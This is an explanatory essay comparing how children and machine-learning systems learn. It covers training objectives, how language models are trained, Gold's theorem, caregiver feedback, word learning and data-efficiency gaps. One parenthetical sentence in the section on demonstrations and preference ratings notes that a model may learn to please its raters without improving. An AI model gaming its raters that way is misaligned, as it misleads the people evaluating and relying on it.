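# How Human Learning Differs from Machine Learning: Supervision, Interaction, Objectives and the Measurement of Intelligence

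## The three kinds of machine learning and how current systems combine them

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs which improve at a task by using data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. Textbooks divide it into three kinds according to the feedback a program gets. In supervised learning it gets correct answers, in unsupervised learning it gets no answers, and in reinforcement learning it gets a score for what it did. Psychologists had theories of how people learn from experience long before computers could do anything similar. Engineers later took parts of reinforcement learning from research on animals, and some cognitive scientists now treat trained networks as provisional models of the mind. Comparing human and machine learning requires some care, because "learning", "reward" and "supervision" have narrower meanings in engineering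 than in ordinary speech.

### The training loop

The philosopher Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, describes learning in general as any computational process that uses input data to improve performance, and he accepts that this includes a word processor changing the font on command. Machine learning is narrower. The program contains adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training changes them to make a chosen quantity, the objective, as small or as large as possible. In a neural network, the parameters are the strengths of the connections between many simple units arranged in layers. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 2.8 trillion parameters.

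Training repeats one short loop. The network takes a batch of examples and produces an output for each, using its present parameters. A formula called the loss turns the gap between those outputs and the desired ones, the targets, into a single number, which is large when the outputs are bad. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every parameter at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. Finally each parameter moves a little in the direction that lowers it, and the next batch comes in. In symbols,

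$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

where θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L(θ) for the slope of the loss at their current values, and η for the size of the step. The name of the method is gradient descent. After many rounds the engineers stop, freeze the parameters and try the network on examples that it did not see in training. Good results there are the purpose of the exercise, since a network could handle the old examples by memorising them.

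Nothing in this loop settles where the targets come from.

### Three ways to set the problem

Suppose that engineers want a program to recognise dogs in photographs. They collect N photographs, and people mark each one "dog" or "not dog". Call the i-th photograph x<sub>i</sub>, its mark (the label) y<sub>i</sub>, and the network's output f<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>). Supervised learning is the search for the parameters that give the smallest average loss:

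$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

A common choice for L is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 for a picture of a spaniel, the loss is 0.51, and if training raises that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. Labels can also be quantities, such as the dog's weight in kilograms. In either case people choose what to predict and supply the photographs, the loss and every label.

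Labels are expensive, and self-supervised learning does without them by cutting the target out of the data. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write this with a rule G that splits a raw sample x into an input and a target:

$$(x_{\text{in}}, x_{\text{tar}}) = G(x), \qquad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{in}}),\, x_{\text{tar}}\big)$$

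Here D is the source of the data and the symbol 𝔼 means the average over it. The loss works as before. Given the sentence "The dog buried its bone", the rule can hide the last word and make "bone" the target. Nobody has to label anything, because the sentence already contains the answer. With photographs, the rule might add random noise to the picture of the spaniel and ask the network to predict the noise, which is how most image generators learn. People still choose the collection and the rule. Dupoux and colleagues count this as a limitation, since both choices usually take considerable expertise and have to suit each domain. Self-supervised learning is today's main form of unsupervised learning. Older forms, such as clustering, have no target. A clustering program sorts the photographs into groups by similarity, and the groups may just as easily turn out to be indoor and outdoor shots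 as dogs and cats.

Reinforcement learning brings in action. Imagine a small robot that has to make friends with dogs. At each step t it observes a situation s<sub>t</sub> (how far away the dog is, whether its ears are back), picks an action a<sub>t</sub> (wait, step closer, hold out a biscuit) and receives a number, the reward r<sub>t</sub>, which depends on both. Its programmers might have chosen +1 for a biscuit taken and −1 for a growl. The rule by which the robot picks actions is its policy, π, and the problem is to find the policy with the largest expected total:

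$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T \,\big]$$

The average is over the randomness in the robot's choices and the dogs' reactions. T is the last step. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a biscuit taken three steps from now has a weight of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

No label shows the robot what it should have done. If it always steps closer and the dogs always growl, it will never discover that waiting works better unless it sometimes waits. The robot therefore has to divide its time between actions that have paid off and actions it knows little about, a difficulty that does not arise when every example arrives with its answer. People supply the reward, the list of possible actions and very often the environment, which may be a simulation. The data come from the robot's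 own behaviour. (Whether one number can express every goal is a matter of dispute, under the name of the reward hypothesis.)

### Problem set-ups and learning mechanisms

All three formulas describe problems and leave open how a system solves them. This is easy to miss because, as Rothschild points out, people usually use "supervised learning" to name both a class of problems and the methods they apply to it.

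Learning chess from wins and losses is a reinforcement learning problem, but it can be solved with a training step that resembles supervised learning. The problem is hard because the only reward comes at the end of the game and does not single out the good moves. A method called temporal-difference learning gets around this by training a network to predict how promising a position is, using the network's own estimate one step later as the label. If the network rates a position at 0.5 and the next position at 0.6, training moves the first rating up towards 0.6.

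Rothschild argues from cases like this that supervised learning is the central mechanism of modern AI, even in systems that don't appear to use it. This is persuasive as a claim about mechanism, but it stretches the word "supervised" to cover targets that the network computes for itself as well as labels that people write. In a comparison with human learners, the source of the feedback matters at least as much as the calculations that follow.

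### How developers build a language model in 2026

A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers build one in stages that together use all three kinds of machine learning.

Pretraining comes first and is self-supervised: the model repeatedly predicts the next token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens for a model whose data and code are entirely public. *K2-Horizon* (Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) reports 15.1 trillion for its largest model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) reports 33 trillion for the larger of its two. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, which also accounts for most of the cost. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and the shorter rounds that continue it took about 47 of 56 days on a cluster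 of up to 1,024 processors. People no longer write all of the training text themselves. About 10 trillion of the K2-Horizon tokens are synthetic, generated by a process that people designed.

A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. In supervised fine-tuning, developers address this by collecting instructions with good answers and training the model to reproduce the answers. The loss is usually the same next-token loss as in pretraining, but now somebody has selected each answer as an example of what the model should do.

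For many requests there is no single right answer to copy, but people can still say which of two answers they prefer. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains how training uses such choices. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict them from thousands of ranked comparisons. In the usual formulation it gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

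$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so that scores of 2 and 1 correspond to a 73% chance that A wins. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, within limits that protect the model's general command of language. Human judgement thus enters as labels in a supervised problem, and the solution to that problem becomes the reward in a reinforcement problem. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, leaves out the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs directly.

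The newest large stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this stage, explains that preference training scores answers with a learned model, whereas this stage scores them with a program, such as a unit test for code or an exact match with a known solution. In the formula above, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward typically arrives when the answer is complete. In a widely used algorithm, which DeepSeek also uses, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer's score is compared with the group's average. If two out of eight answers are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less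 likely. If all eight are wrong, their scores are identical and the model learns nothing from them, which is why Verma advises checking the spread of scores within the group when the reward is stuck at zero. The tasks can be much longer than an arithmetic problem. In *K2-Horizon*, the model works in a sandbox, with a search engine or with a simulated user, and a verifier scores the outcome.

Developers combine these methods in different ways. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on examples, then on preference pairs, then with reinforcement learning. The largest K2-Horizon model started with reinforcement learning and ended with demonstrations, and the team's outline of its training includes no stage of human comparisons. DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model for tasks that are hard to check. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the language model itself judges answers to these tasks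 against written rubrics, which requires only a small set of human annotations. More of the human work now goes into writing rubrics and checkers, and less into rating answers one by one.

### In-context learning

The kinds of learning described so far change a model's weights before release. Something that looks like learning also happens after release, while the weights stay the same. Suppose a user invents a dog breed called the "velk", describes three dogs that belong to it and two that do not, and asks about a sixth. A capable model will usually work out the pattern and answer correctly. The descriptions are part of its input, and it computes each new token from everything in that input. Improvement within one session from what the model has read or done there is called in-context learning. Models now have a lot of room for it, with the DeepSeek-V4 models accepting a million tokens at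 once.

In-context learning counts as learning in the wide sense, because input data improves performance, but not if learning means adjusting parameters. Dupoux and colleagues, who take the strict view, hold that deployed models learn essentially nothing. Rothschild separates a slow process, training, from a fast one, the use of the trained network, and regards the flexible reasoning of the fast process as a product of the slow one. That is a sensible description of the machinery, but in-context learning is still the part of a language model's operation that most resembles a person picking something up on the job, because no engineer selects the examples or computes a loss, and a few cases can be enough. Unlike a person, the model loses what it learned when the session ends, unless some software saves the text and supplies it again.

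### What psychologists mean by learning

Psychology textbooks usually define learning as a lasting change in behaviour or knowledge that results from experience. This definition excludes changes caused by growth or tiredness, and in-context learning fits it awkwardly because the change must be lasting. The definition does not refer to an objective or parameters.

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms to fill the gap. In classical conditioning, an animal learns to expect one event to follow another, as Pavlov's dog expected food after the bell. In an influential account by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, these expectations change in proportion to the prediction error, and Rescorla noted that this closely resembles a rule for training neural networks. In operant conditioning, an action becomes more or less frequent depending on its consequences. Other researchers hold that much of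 human learning is a different kind of process, in which people form hypotheses and test them against evidence. The question is still open, and no one has found a biological implementation of the algorithms that train today's networks.

Children also do not keep to one kind of problem at a time. Dupoux and colleagues describe a toddler with a new toy, who may try things at random, copy another child, follow a caretaker's instructions or pause to imagine what the toy could do. Similarly, a two-year-old might meet a spaniel in the park and hear her father say "dog", which gives her a label. As the dog chases a ball, she predicts where it will go, and what happens next supplies the target. She then holds out her hand and the dog licks it, which she enjoys, so she also gets a reward. All three formulas fit the episode, but each describes only part of it, so there is no good answer to whether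 the child is "really" a supervised learner. A match between her situation and one of the formulas is also no evidence that her brain runs gradient descent.

More useful questions concern the conditions under which people and machines learn, which appear to differ in four ways. The first is supervision, or how much of what a learner knows came from correct answers provided by someone else. The second is interaction, or whether the learner can act on the world to find things out or must take the data as they come. The third is the objective, which other people may fix in advance or the learner may choose for itself. The fourth is continuation, because training ends for most machines, while people keep learning all their lives.

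## Supervision: labels for machines, teaching and correction for people

Every photograph in a supervised training set comes with its correct answer. Language researchers have long asked whether children get anything comparable, and they have recorded what parents say when a child makes a mistake. A three-year-old who says "I eated the food" is using a form she has probably never heard from an adult, and she will eventually say "ate" instead. Researchers disagree about whether other people's reactions bring about that change.

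### Gold's theorem

Each sentence a child hears is positive evidence that a string of words belongs to the language. Negative evidence is information that a string does not belong. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains why a lack of negative evidence looks like a problem. Suppose a child's private grammar allows every sentence of English plus some extra ones, such as "Kicked Mary the boy". Every sentence she hears fits this grammar, so none can show her that it allows too much. Yet children do not end up speaking such enlarged languages.

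In 1967 E. Mark Gold formalized this kind of puzzle mathematically. He defined a language as a set of sentences. The learner has a list of candidate languages, receives sentences from the true one and guesses a language after each sentence. The sentences can come in any order and can repeat, but every sentence in the language must appear at least once. The learner succeeds if, after some finite time, its guess is correct and never changes again. Gold called this identification in the limit. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every language in the class, whatever order the sentences come in.

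Take some toy languages whose only sentences are "good", "very good", "very very good" and so on. L<sub>1</sub> allows at most one "very", L<sub>2</sub> at most two, and L<sub>∞</sub> any number:

$$L_1 \subset L_2 \subset L_3 \subset \dots \qquad L_\infty = L_1 \cup L_2 \cup L_3 \cup \dots$$

An opponent can defeat any learner, whatever its memory, strategy or biases. The opponent presents sentences from L<sub>1</sub> until the learner guesses L<sub>1</sub>, as it eventually must, because L<sub>1</sub> may be the true language. The opponent then adds "very very good" and keeps to L<sub>2</sub> until the learner guesses L<sub>2</sub>, and continues up the list. If the learner keeps following, it changes its guess for ever, while the sentences together make up L<sub>∞</sub>. If it stops following, either by staying with a smaller language or by jumping to L<sub>∞</sub>, it is also wrong, because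 the opponent can keep presenting sentences from the current language for ever. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that negative examples remove this difficulty. The learner can guess L<sub>∞</sub> until it finds out that some sentence is not in the language, say one with five "very"s, and then only a finite number of candidates remain.

Johnson shows that Gold's theorem does not establish that grammar is innate, although many cognitive scientists read it as support for that view. They argue that children who learn without negative evidence must start with a restricted list of languages. Gold requires a learner to arrive at exactly the right language from every order of examples, including misleading orders that no family would produce, but he sets no deadline. A child has to learn only from ordinary talk and may end up with a language slightly different from her parents',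 but she has to do it within a few years. A learner could therefore meet either standard without meeting the other. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, which is not a problem for people who use calculators.

Learners can also use the absence of an expected form as evidence. A child who expects "eated" and hears "ate" has made a failed prediction, and this indirect negative evidence could lead her to drop "eated". Language models get something similar automatically, because their probabilities for the next token add up to one, so training that raises the probability of "ate" must lower the probability of something else. Johnson accepts that indirect evidence would solve the everyday problem of how children abandon a grammar that allows too much, but Gold's proof still applies because it covers learners that use such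 evidence.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's setting, in which an adversary chooses the order of the examples, but changed the task. Their learner only has to produce new sentences that belong to the language, not identify which language it is. They proved that this is possible from positive examples alone for every countable list of infinite languages. For instance, if the candidates are "all strings" and "all strings of even length", a learner that produces only even-length strings is correct in either case, though it may produce only a narrow part of the language. Since language models also produce sentences, the result removes any purely logical reason to think that they would need corrections to write grammatically.

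### How parents respond to mistakes

Researchers have used recordings of family conversations to check whether children receive corrections. In a 1970 study, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon compared the child utterances that parents followed with signs of approval, such as "That's right", with those they followed with "That's wrong" or "No". They found that approval depended on whether the utterance was true and had no link with grammar. When a boy called Adam said "And Walt Disney comes on Tuesday", which is grammatical, his mother told him that he was mistaken. Open disapproval of any kind also appears to be scarce. *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions* counted word pairs such as "right" and "wrong" in CHILDES, a large archive of family conversations, and found about 20 positive words for each negative one.

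However, Brown and Hanlon could find only corrections that contained one of their marker words. Seedhouse (2010), in *How Research Methodologies Influence Findings*, went back to two hours of the same recordings. In one exchange Adam, now three years and four months old, asks "did he took his pencil sharpener?" His mother repeats the question with "take", and a few turns later Adam says "did he take it?" Using the correct form later in the same conversation is weak evidence of lasting learning, but the exchange does show a kind of correction that the original search missed.

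Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, studied such replies in recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. The adults reformulated children's utterances that contained errors significantly more often than they repeated correct ones. They did so at similar rates for errors of pronunciation, word form, word choice and word order, and more often with younger children. The children were evidently paying attention, since they sometimes repeated the corrected part or said "yeah", and they rejected reformulations that got their meaning wrong.

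A reformulation is the closest thing in a toddler's life to a label. It gives her the correct form, and she can find her error by comparing it with what she said. But she has to recognise that her mother is restating what she meant, not adding a remark.

Ten years earlier, Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, had argued that feedback of this general kind cannot teach children which sentences are ungrammatical. Parents' replies are noisy. Suppose, for illustration, that they say "What?" after 20% of ungrammatical sentences and 12% of grammatical ones. If a child starts with even odds, hearing "What?" should raise the odds that her sentence was wrong to only 5 to 3, and any other reply should lower them slightly. Marcus calculated that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to be reasonably certain that it was ungrammatical. He added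 that no type of feedback reaches all children at all ages for all errors, and that some of the apparent feedback is an artefact, because parents speak grammatically and so their exact repetitions must mostly follow grammatical sentences.

The figure of 85 assumes that the child judges each sentence separately, but a learner that generalises can pool weak evidence from hundreds of different sentences. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) tested this on small language models in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* They could give the models one type of feedback at a time, which would not be permissible with children. They first trained the models on up to 10 million words of speech to children. They then trained reward models to predict how real caregivers would respond to an utterance, and used these for reinforcement learning.

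| Type of caregiver response used as reward | Change in share of grammatical utterances, 1 million words | Same, 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses the child's sentence structure ("I eat", "Mommy eats too") | +7.7 points | +6.0 points |
| Asks for clarification ("what?"), used as a penalty | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Shows positive emotion | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Stays on the child's topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

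The most useful signal was therefore very close to the one Marcus had dismissed as an artefact. Caregivers reuse well-formed structures because they are competent speakers, and a learner can exploit that regularity even though the caregivers aren't trying to teach. Using staying on topic as a reward probably did harm because parents also stay on topic when they reformulate an error, so the reward encouraged the error.

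None of these rewards reliably improved the models' scores on tests of picking the grammatical sentence from two nearly identical ones, although an artificial reward aimed directly at grammatical errors did. *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, an earlier study by Nikolaus and Fourtassi that used only clarification requests, had the same mixed result. Natural feedback can change what a learner tends to say, but there is no good evidence yet that it teaches new grammatical rules, so Marcus's weaker conclusion, that children do not need such feedback, still stands.

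### Why a spoken word is not a label

Parents name things all day, but these names are less explicit than the labels in a machine's training data, because the child has to work out which part of the sound goes with which part of the scene. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine illustrated the difficulty with someone who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit goes by. The word might mean the rabbit, its ears or the grass it is hopping on. The makers of a labelled photograph collection remove this ambiguity in advance by deciding that each picture gets one name from a fixed list and that the name refers to the animal.

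She can do this by comparing scenes. If she hears "bosa" once when a ball and a cup are in view and again when a ball and a shoe are in view, the word more likely means the ball. Smith and Yu (2008), in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, tested this with infants of 12 and 14 months, using six made-up words and six objects. Each of 30 slides showed two objects while the infants heard two words, and nothing indicated which word went with which object. In under four minutes, every word had occurred ten times with its object. When the infants then heard one word and saw two objects, they looked longer at the right one, although no one had told them at any point whether they were right.

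Psychologists disagree about how people learn words in such experiments. Some think learners keep a rough tally of everything that occurs with a word, while others think they make a single guess and replace it when it fails. Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues (2023) review the field in *What have we learned from 15 years of research* and conclude that both processes probably operate. For example, adults who fail to learn a word in one session learn it faster in the next, which suggests that they had kept partial knowledge of it.

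The same review gives reasons not to overstate the method's importance. Most experiments use few words and test them immediately, it is unclear how long young children remember what they learn, and people generally learn less this way than when somebody explicitly pairs a word with its object. In everyday scenes, according to *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning*, one object often dominates an infant's view, which helps if the parent is naming that object but misleads the infant if not. Cross-situational learning shows that children can learn some words without labels, but not that labels are useless to them.

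### What a teacher adds

A teacher chooses examples, and the choice is itself informative. Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum worked this out in 2007 as a theory of word learning. Suppose that a teacher points to three Dalmatians and calls each one a "dax". The word could mean "Dalmatian" or "dog". If the teacher picks examples at random from the things the word applies to, then the probability of any particular n examples under a hypothesis h that covers |h| objects is

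$$P(\text{examples} \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

as long as h covers all of them, and zero otherwise. Say the child knows of 10 Dalmatians and 100 dogs. The three examples have a probability of (1/10)³, or one in a thousand, if "dax" means Dalmatian, and (1/100)³, or one in a million, if it means dog. They favour "Dalmatian" by 1,000 to 1. This is the size principle: among the meanings that fit, the smallest gains most from each new example. It would be a strange coincidence for someone teaching the word "dog" to hit on three Dalmatians.

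The child's prior matters too. If she starts out thinking that a new word is 20 times more likely to mean a familiar kind, such as "dog", than "Dalmatian", one Dalmatian example still leaves "dog" ahead by 2 to 1, because it favors "Dalmatian" by only 10 to 1. Three examples favor "Dalmatian" by 1,000 to 1, which puts it ahead by 50 to 1.

Now suppose that the child herself picks three animals, all Dalmatians, and asks of each whether it is a dax. The answer is yes every time, as it would be under either meaning, so the ratio is 1 to 1 and she has learned nothing about which is right. Xu and Tenenbaum compared these two situations using invented objects. Both preschoolers and adults kept to the narrower meaning when a knowledgeable teacher had chosen the examples, but not when they had picked the examples themselves. Other researchers later found that the preference for narrow meanings vanished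 when the examples appeared one after another. In 2018, Molly Lewis and Michael Frank settled much of the question with 12 experiments on 600 people, in which the effect survived changes in timing but depended on the order of the trials.

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely have proposed that infants are ready for teaching from the start. In their theory of natural pedagogy, eye contact, a special tone of voice or the infant's name signals that an adult is about to show something general that is worth learning. In a well-known 2002 experiment by Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király, 14-month-old infants watched a woman switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. For some infants, her hands were holding a blanket around her, and for others, they lay free on the table. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her hands free used their own heads, compared with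 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied. Gergely and his colleagues proposed that the infants had looked for a reason for her action and inferred that, if her hands were free, she must have had some purpose in using her head.

The study tested only 27 infants, and the explanation is contested. Markus Paulus and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that infants need to put their hands on the table to lean forward, so they may simply copy the posture they can match. Miriam Beisert and colleagues suggested in 2012 that the blanket may have distracted the infants, and they reversed the result by changing how eye-catching the surroundings were. But Király, Csibra and Gergely found in 2013 that infants copied selectively only when the adult addressed them, which a distracting blanket does not explain. There is good evidence that infants copy some actions and not others, but it remains uncertain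 whether they do so at this age by reasoning about a teacher's choices.

The evidence from older children is firmer, and it shows that teaching can limit exploration. In 2011 Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues gave 85 preschoolers a toy that squeaked and also did three less obvious things. An adult taught one group about the squeak, gave a second group the same lesson but broke off abruptly, made the toy squeak as if by accident for a third, and demonstrated nothing to the fourth. The taught children played for about two minutes on average, compared with more than three for those who saw no demonstration, and they discovered fewer of the other functions. Their behaviour makes sense if they assumed that a teacher who knew the toy and had time to finish would have shown them anything else it did. In 2016 Laura Shneidman and colleagues found the same effect among two-year-olds in the United States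 and in Yucatec Mayan communities, where adults teach small children much less, so it does not seem to be learned at school.

### Demonstrations and preference ratings

Developers teach language models in two comparable ways, by writing answers for them to reproduce and by ranking answers they have produced. A demonstration is rich. If it is 200 tokens long, it supplies 200 targets, each with a definite right answer. But it is positive evidence only, and it shows one good answer without showing what made it better than others. A preference rating is poor by comparison. A choice between two answers is a single yes or no, at most one bit of information, and it does not point to the sentence that spoiled the losing answer. In return, it is about the model's own output and says that one thing is worse than another, which no demonstration can do. People can also rank answers that they could not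 have written. (A model may learn to please its raters without getting better, a problem that belongs with the predefined objective.)

Preference ratings therefore have much in common with a parent's "what?". In *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025) go further and call them an idealised form of the feedback that children get. They gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 fragments such as "The dog who ate the cakes", to continue with "is" or "are". People often wrongly choose "are" because the nearby noun is plural. Across nine types of sentence, the accuracy of the version without preference training did not correlate with that of people (−0.04), whereas the version with it behaved more like them and made their typical mistakes. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the second version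 had also learned from demonstrations, and either kind of training could explain the difference.

The analogy is weaker on the teacher's side. Raters compare finished answers because it is their job, while parents respond because they want to know what the child means. Parents also adjust their help as the child develops. *Pragmatic Modelling in Language Learning* (2026) followed how caregivers help children ask and answer questions by reformulating, affirming and giving examples, and found that the frequency and complexity of this help change over time, rather like a tailored curriculum. A set of ratings stays the same as the model improves, unless developers collect new ones.

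The usual training methods leave a model little room to infer what its teacher intended. A network learning to sort pictures into "dax" and "not dax" takes the pictures as given, like the child who picked the dogs herself. Its loss doesn't account for the suspicious coincidence of seeing three Dalmatians if "dax" meant any dog. A model that has to predict the examples themselves does better, because any probability it gives to poodles leaves less for Dalmatians. This favours narrow meanings, much as the size principle does. But the calculation is the same whether a teacher selected the examples or they turned up by accident, a distinction that preschoolers respond to. A reward model does include a simple assumption about raters, that they usually choose the answer with the higher score, but it doesn't represent why they were asked about these two answers or what they would have preferred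 to see instead.

Children can infer a lot from small cues. *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions* found that children tended to revise an answer when someone who knew the truth asked again, even though the question contained no correction. A trained language model may well do the same in conversation, since human writing is full of people working out what others mean. If so, the model has learned about intentions from text and can use them in context, but the procedure that adjusts its weights still does not take intentions into account.

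### Schooling

People who call human learning "unsupervised" are usually thinking of small children, and for a first language they are largely right. Children learn many words quickly with little overt teaching, which led researchers to look for mechanisms that need no teaching signal, according to *Multiple components of statistical word learning are resource dependent*. But hardly anyone learns to read, do long division or write a program that way. A child who matches letters to sounds while a teacher corrects her is doing supervised learning in nearly the machine-learning sense, and a marked spelling test is a set of labels. The effects of teaching are large enough to show up in general tests of ability. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by roughly one to five points.

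The fair human comparison for a language model that writes software or proves theorems is an adult with fifteen or twenty years of formal education. Comparing the model's labelled examples with a toddler's few corrections leaves out most of the supervision that adult received. The word "unsupervised" also doesn't distinguish human learning from machine learning, because pretraining uses no human labels either, and demonstrations and ratings are a small fraction of what a model reads.

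School lessons differ from a training set in what they contain. A pupil may subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. A teacher who sees this can name the mistake, explain why the method fails and set three problems that expose it. One explanation may replace hundreds of marked answers. Developers can give a model the same explanation in a prompt, and the model will often follow it. But for the lesson to outlast the session, they generally have to turn the explanation into examples, ratings or a reward.

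## Learning by observation, and how much data it takes

Infants watch and listen for months before anyone can explain anything to them, and much of the speech they hear is other people talking to each other. A self-supervised network starts in a similar position, because its data comes without labels. Infants can learn from exposure alone, sometimes within minutes, but language models use far more language than infants hear, and researchers disagree about why.

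### Two minutes of artificial speech

Speakers rarely pause between words, so an infant who hears "prettybaby" has to find out that "pretty" is a word and "tyba" is not. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport tested whether eight-month-olds could do this from statistics alone. In the harder of their two experiments, 24 infants listened for two minutes to a synthetic voice that ran four invented words together in random order, as in "golatudaropipabikutibudo". It did not pause or stress any syllable. The only clue was the transitional probability from one syllable, X, to the next, Y:

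$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{\text{number of times } XY \text{ occurs}}{\text{number of times } X \text{ occurs}}$$

Inside a word this probability is 1, since "la" always follows "go". At the end of a word it drops to about 1/3, because any of the other three words can come next.

The researchers then played the infants words, such as "pabiku", and part-words, such as "tudaro", which joins the end of one word to the beginning of another. The infants listened to part-words for 7.6 seconds on average and to words for 6.8 seconds. Infants often attend longer to what is less familiar, so the difference suggests that they had picked out the words. But they had heard the part-words less often than the words, so they might have noticed only how frequent each string was. In 1998 the same team made the words and part-words equally frequent, and infants still listened longer to the part-words.

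A network that predicts the next syllable would also learn these statistics. After training on the stream, its loss would be −ln 1 = 0 inside a word and −ln(1/3) ≈ 1.10 at the start of the next one, so peaks in the loss would mark the boundaries. Jeffrey Elman showed something similar in 1990 with a small network trained on letters without spaces. Its errors were large at the start of a word and shrank as the word went on. Language models are trained on the same objective at a much larger scale.

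Infants and networks learn similar things, but infants may learn them in a different way. Some psychologists think that infants store short chunks of sound, which grow stronger when they recur and otherwise fade, without predicting anything. It is also unclear how far the ability extends. Elizabeth Johnson and Michael Tyler found in 2010 that infants failed to pick out invented words that differed in length, as real words do. But in 2009, Bruna Pelucchi, Jessica Hay and Saffran had found that American eight-month-olds could use transitional probabilities in natural Italian, which was new to them. Real speech has other clues, such as rhythm and familiar words, and infants probably use several together.

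### The size of the data gap

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimated that a child hears at most about a million words a month, and only about 100,000 where people talk little. A 20-year-old who reads a lot may have taken in 400 million words. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition for models with small training sets, put a 12-year-old's total below 100 million. The table compares these figures with the roughly 15 trillion tokens used to train the largest K2-Horizon model.

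| Person | Words heard or read | Model's tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, little talk at home | 6 million | 2,500,000 |
| Five-year-old, a lot of talk | 60 million | 250,000 |
| Twelve-year-old | 100 million | 150,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 37,500 |

A token is usually a bit shorter than an English word, so the true ratios are perhaps a quarter lower. For DeepSeek-V4, with 33 trillion tokens, the ratios are more than twice as high.

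These ratios compare the total data each learner received, so they are easy to overinterpret. The model also learned chemistry, several programming languages and a good deal of law, and its developers kept adding text because more text kept improving it. Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of data, so measuring it requires finding how much data each learner needs to reach the same level. Frank adds that the tests are rarely equal, because researchers tend to give models hard reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of support.

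Still, he expects that a gap would survive fairer tests. In August 2026, he told *MIT Technology Review* for its article "Kids outlearn AI" that toddlers begin to speak in sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as saying that if you train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 30 million words, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". The gap has four main explanations, which can all be partly true: children may start with more built in, get richer data, get it from people who are talking to them, or have a better way of learning.

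### Evolution as a kind of pretraining

A newborn's brain is the result of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while a network usually starts from random numbers. Some of what evolution provides is quite specific. In 2005 Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues hatched chicks in darkness, then showed them moving points of light. The chicks preferred patterns that moved like an animal, although they had never seen one. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke holds that human infants likewise begin with "core knowledge" of objects, agents and number, on which later learning builds.

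The genome is too small for evolution to have literally done the pretraining, though some people argue that it did and that the data gap is therefore an illusion. The genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or some 750 megabytes, and most of it has nothing to do with the brain. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, almost 1,900 times as much. Evolution therefore cannot have passed on anything like a trained network's weights, a point the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made in 2019 under the name "genomic bottleneck". It also cannot have passed on English, since a baby adopted from anywhere in the world learns the language of its new home.

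The genome has room for a plan for the brain's wiring, along with rules for learning and some early preferences. Passing these on is closer to choosing an architecture and a loss than to pretraining. If evolution's trials count as part of a child's data, then a language model's data should also include decades of failed designs, and arguably the evolution of the people who wrote its training text. Counting data this way does not close the gap between children and language models either.

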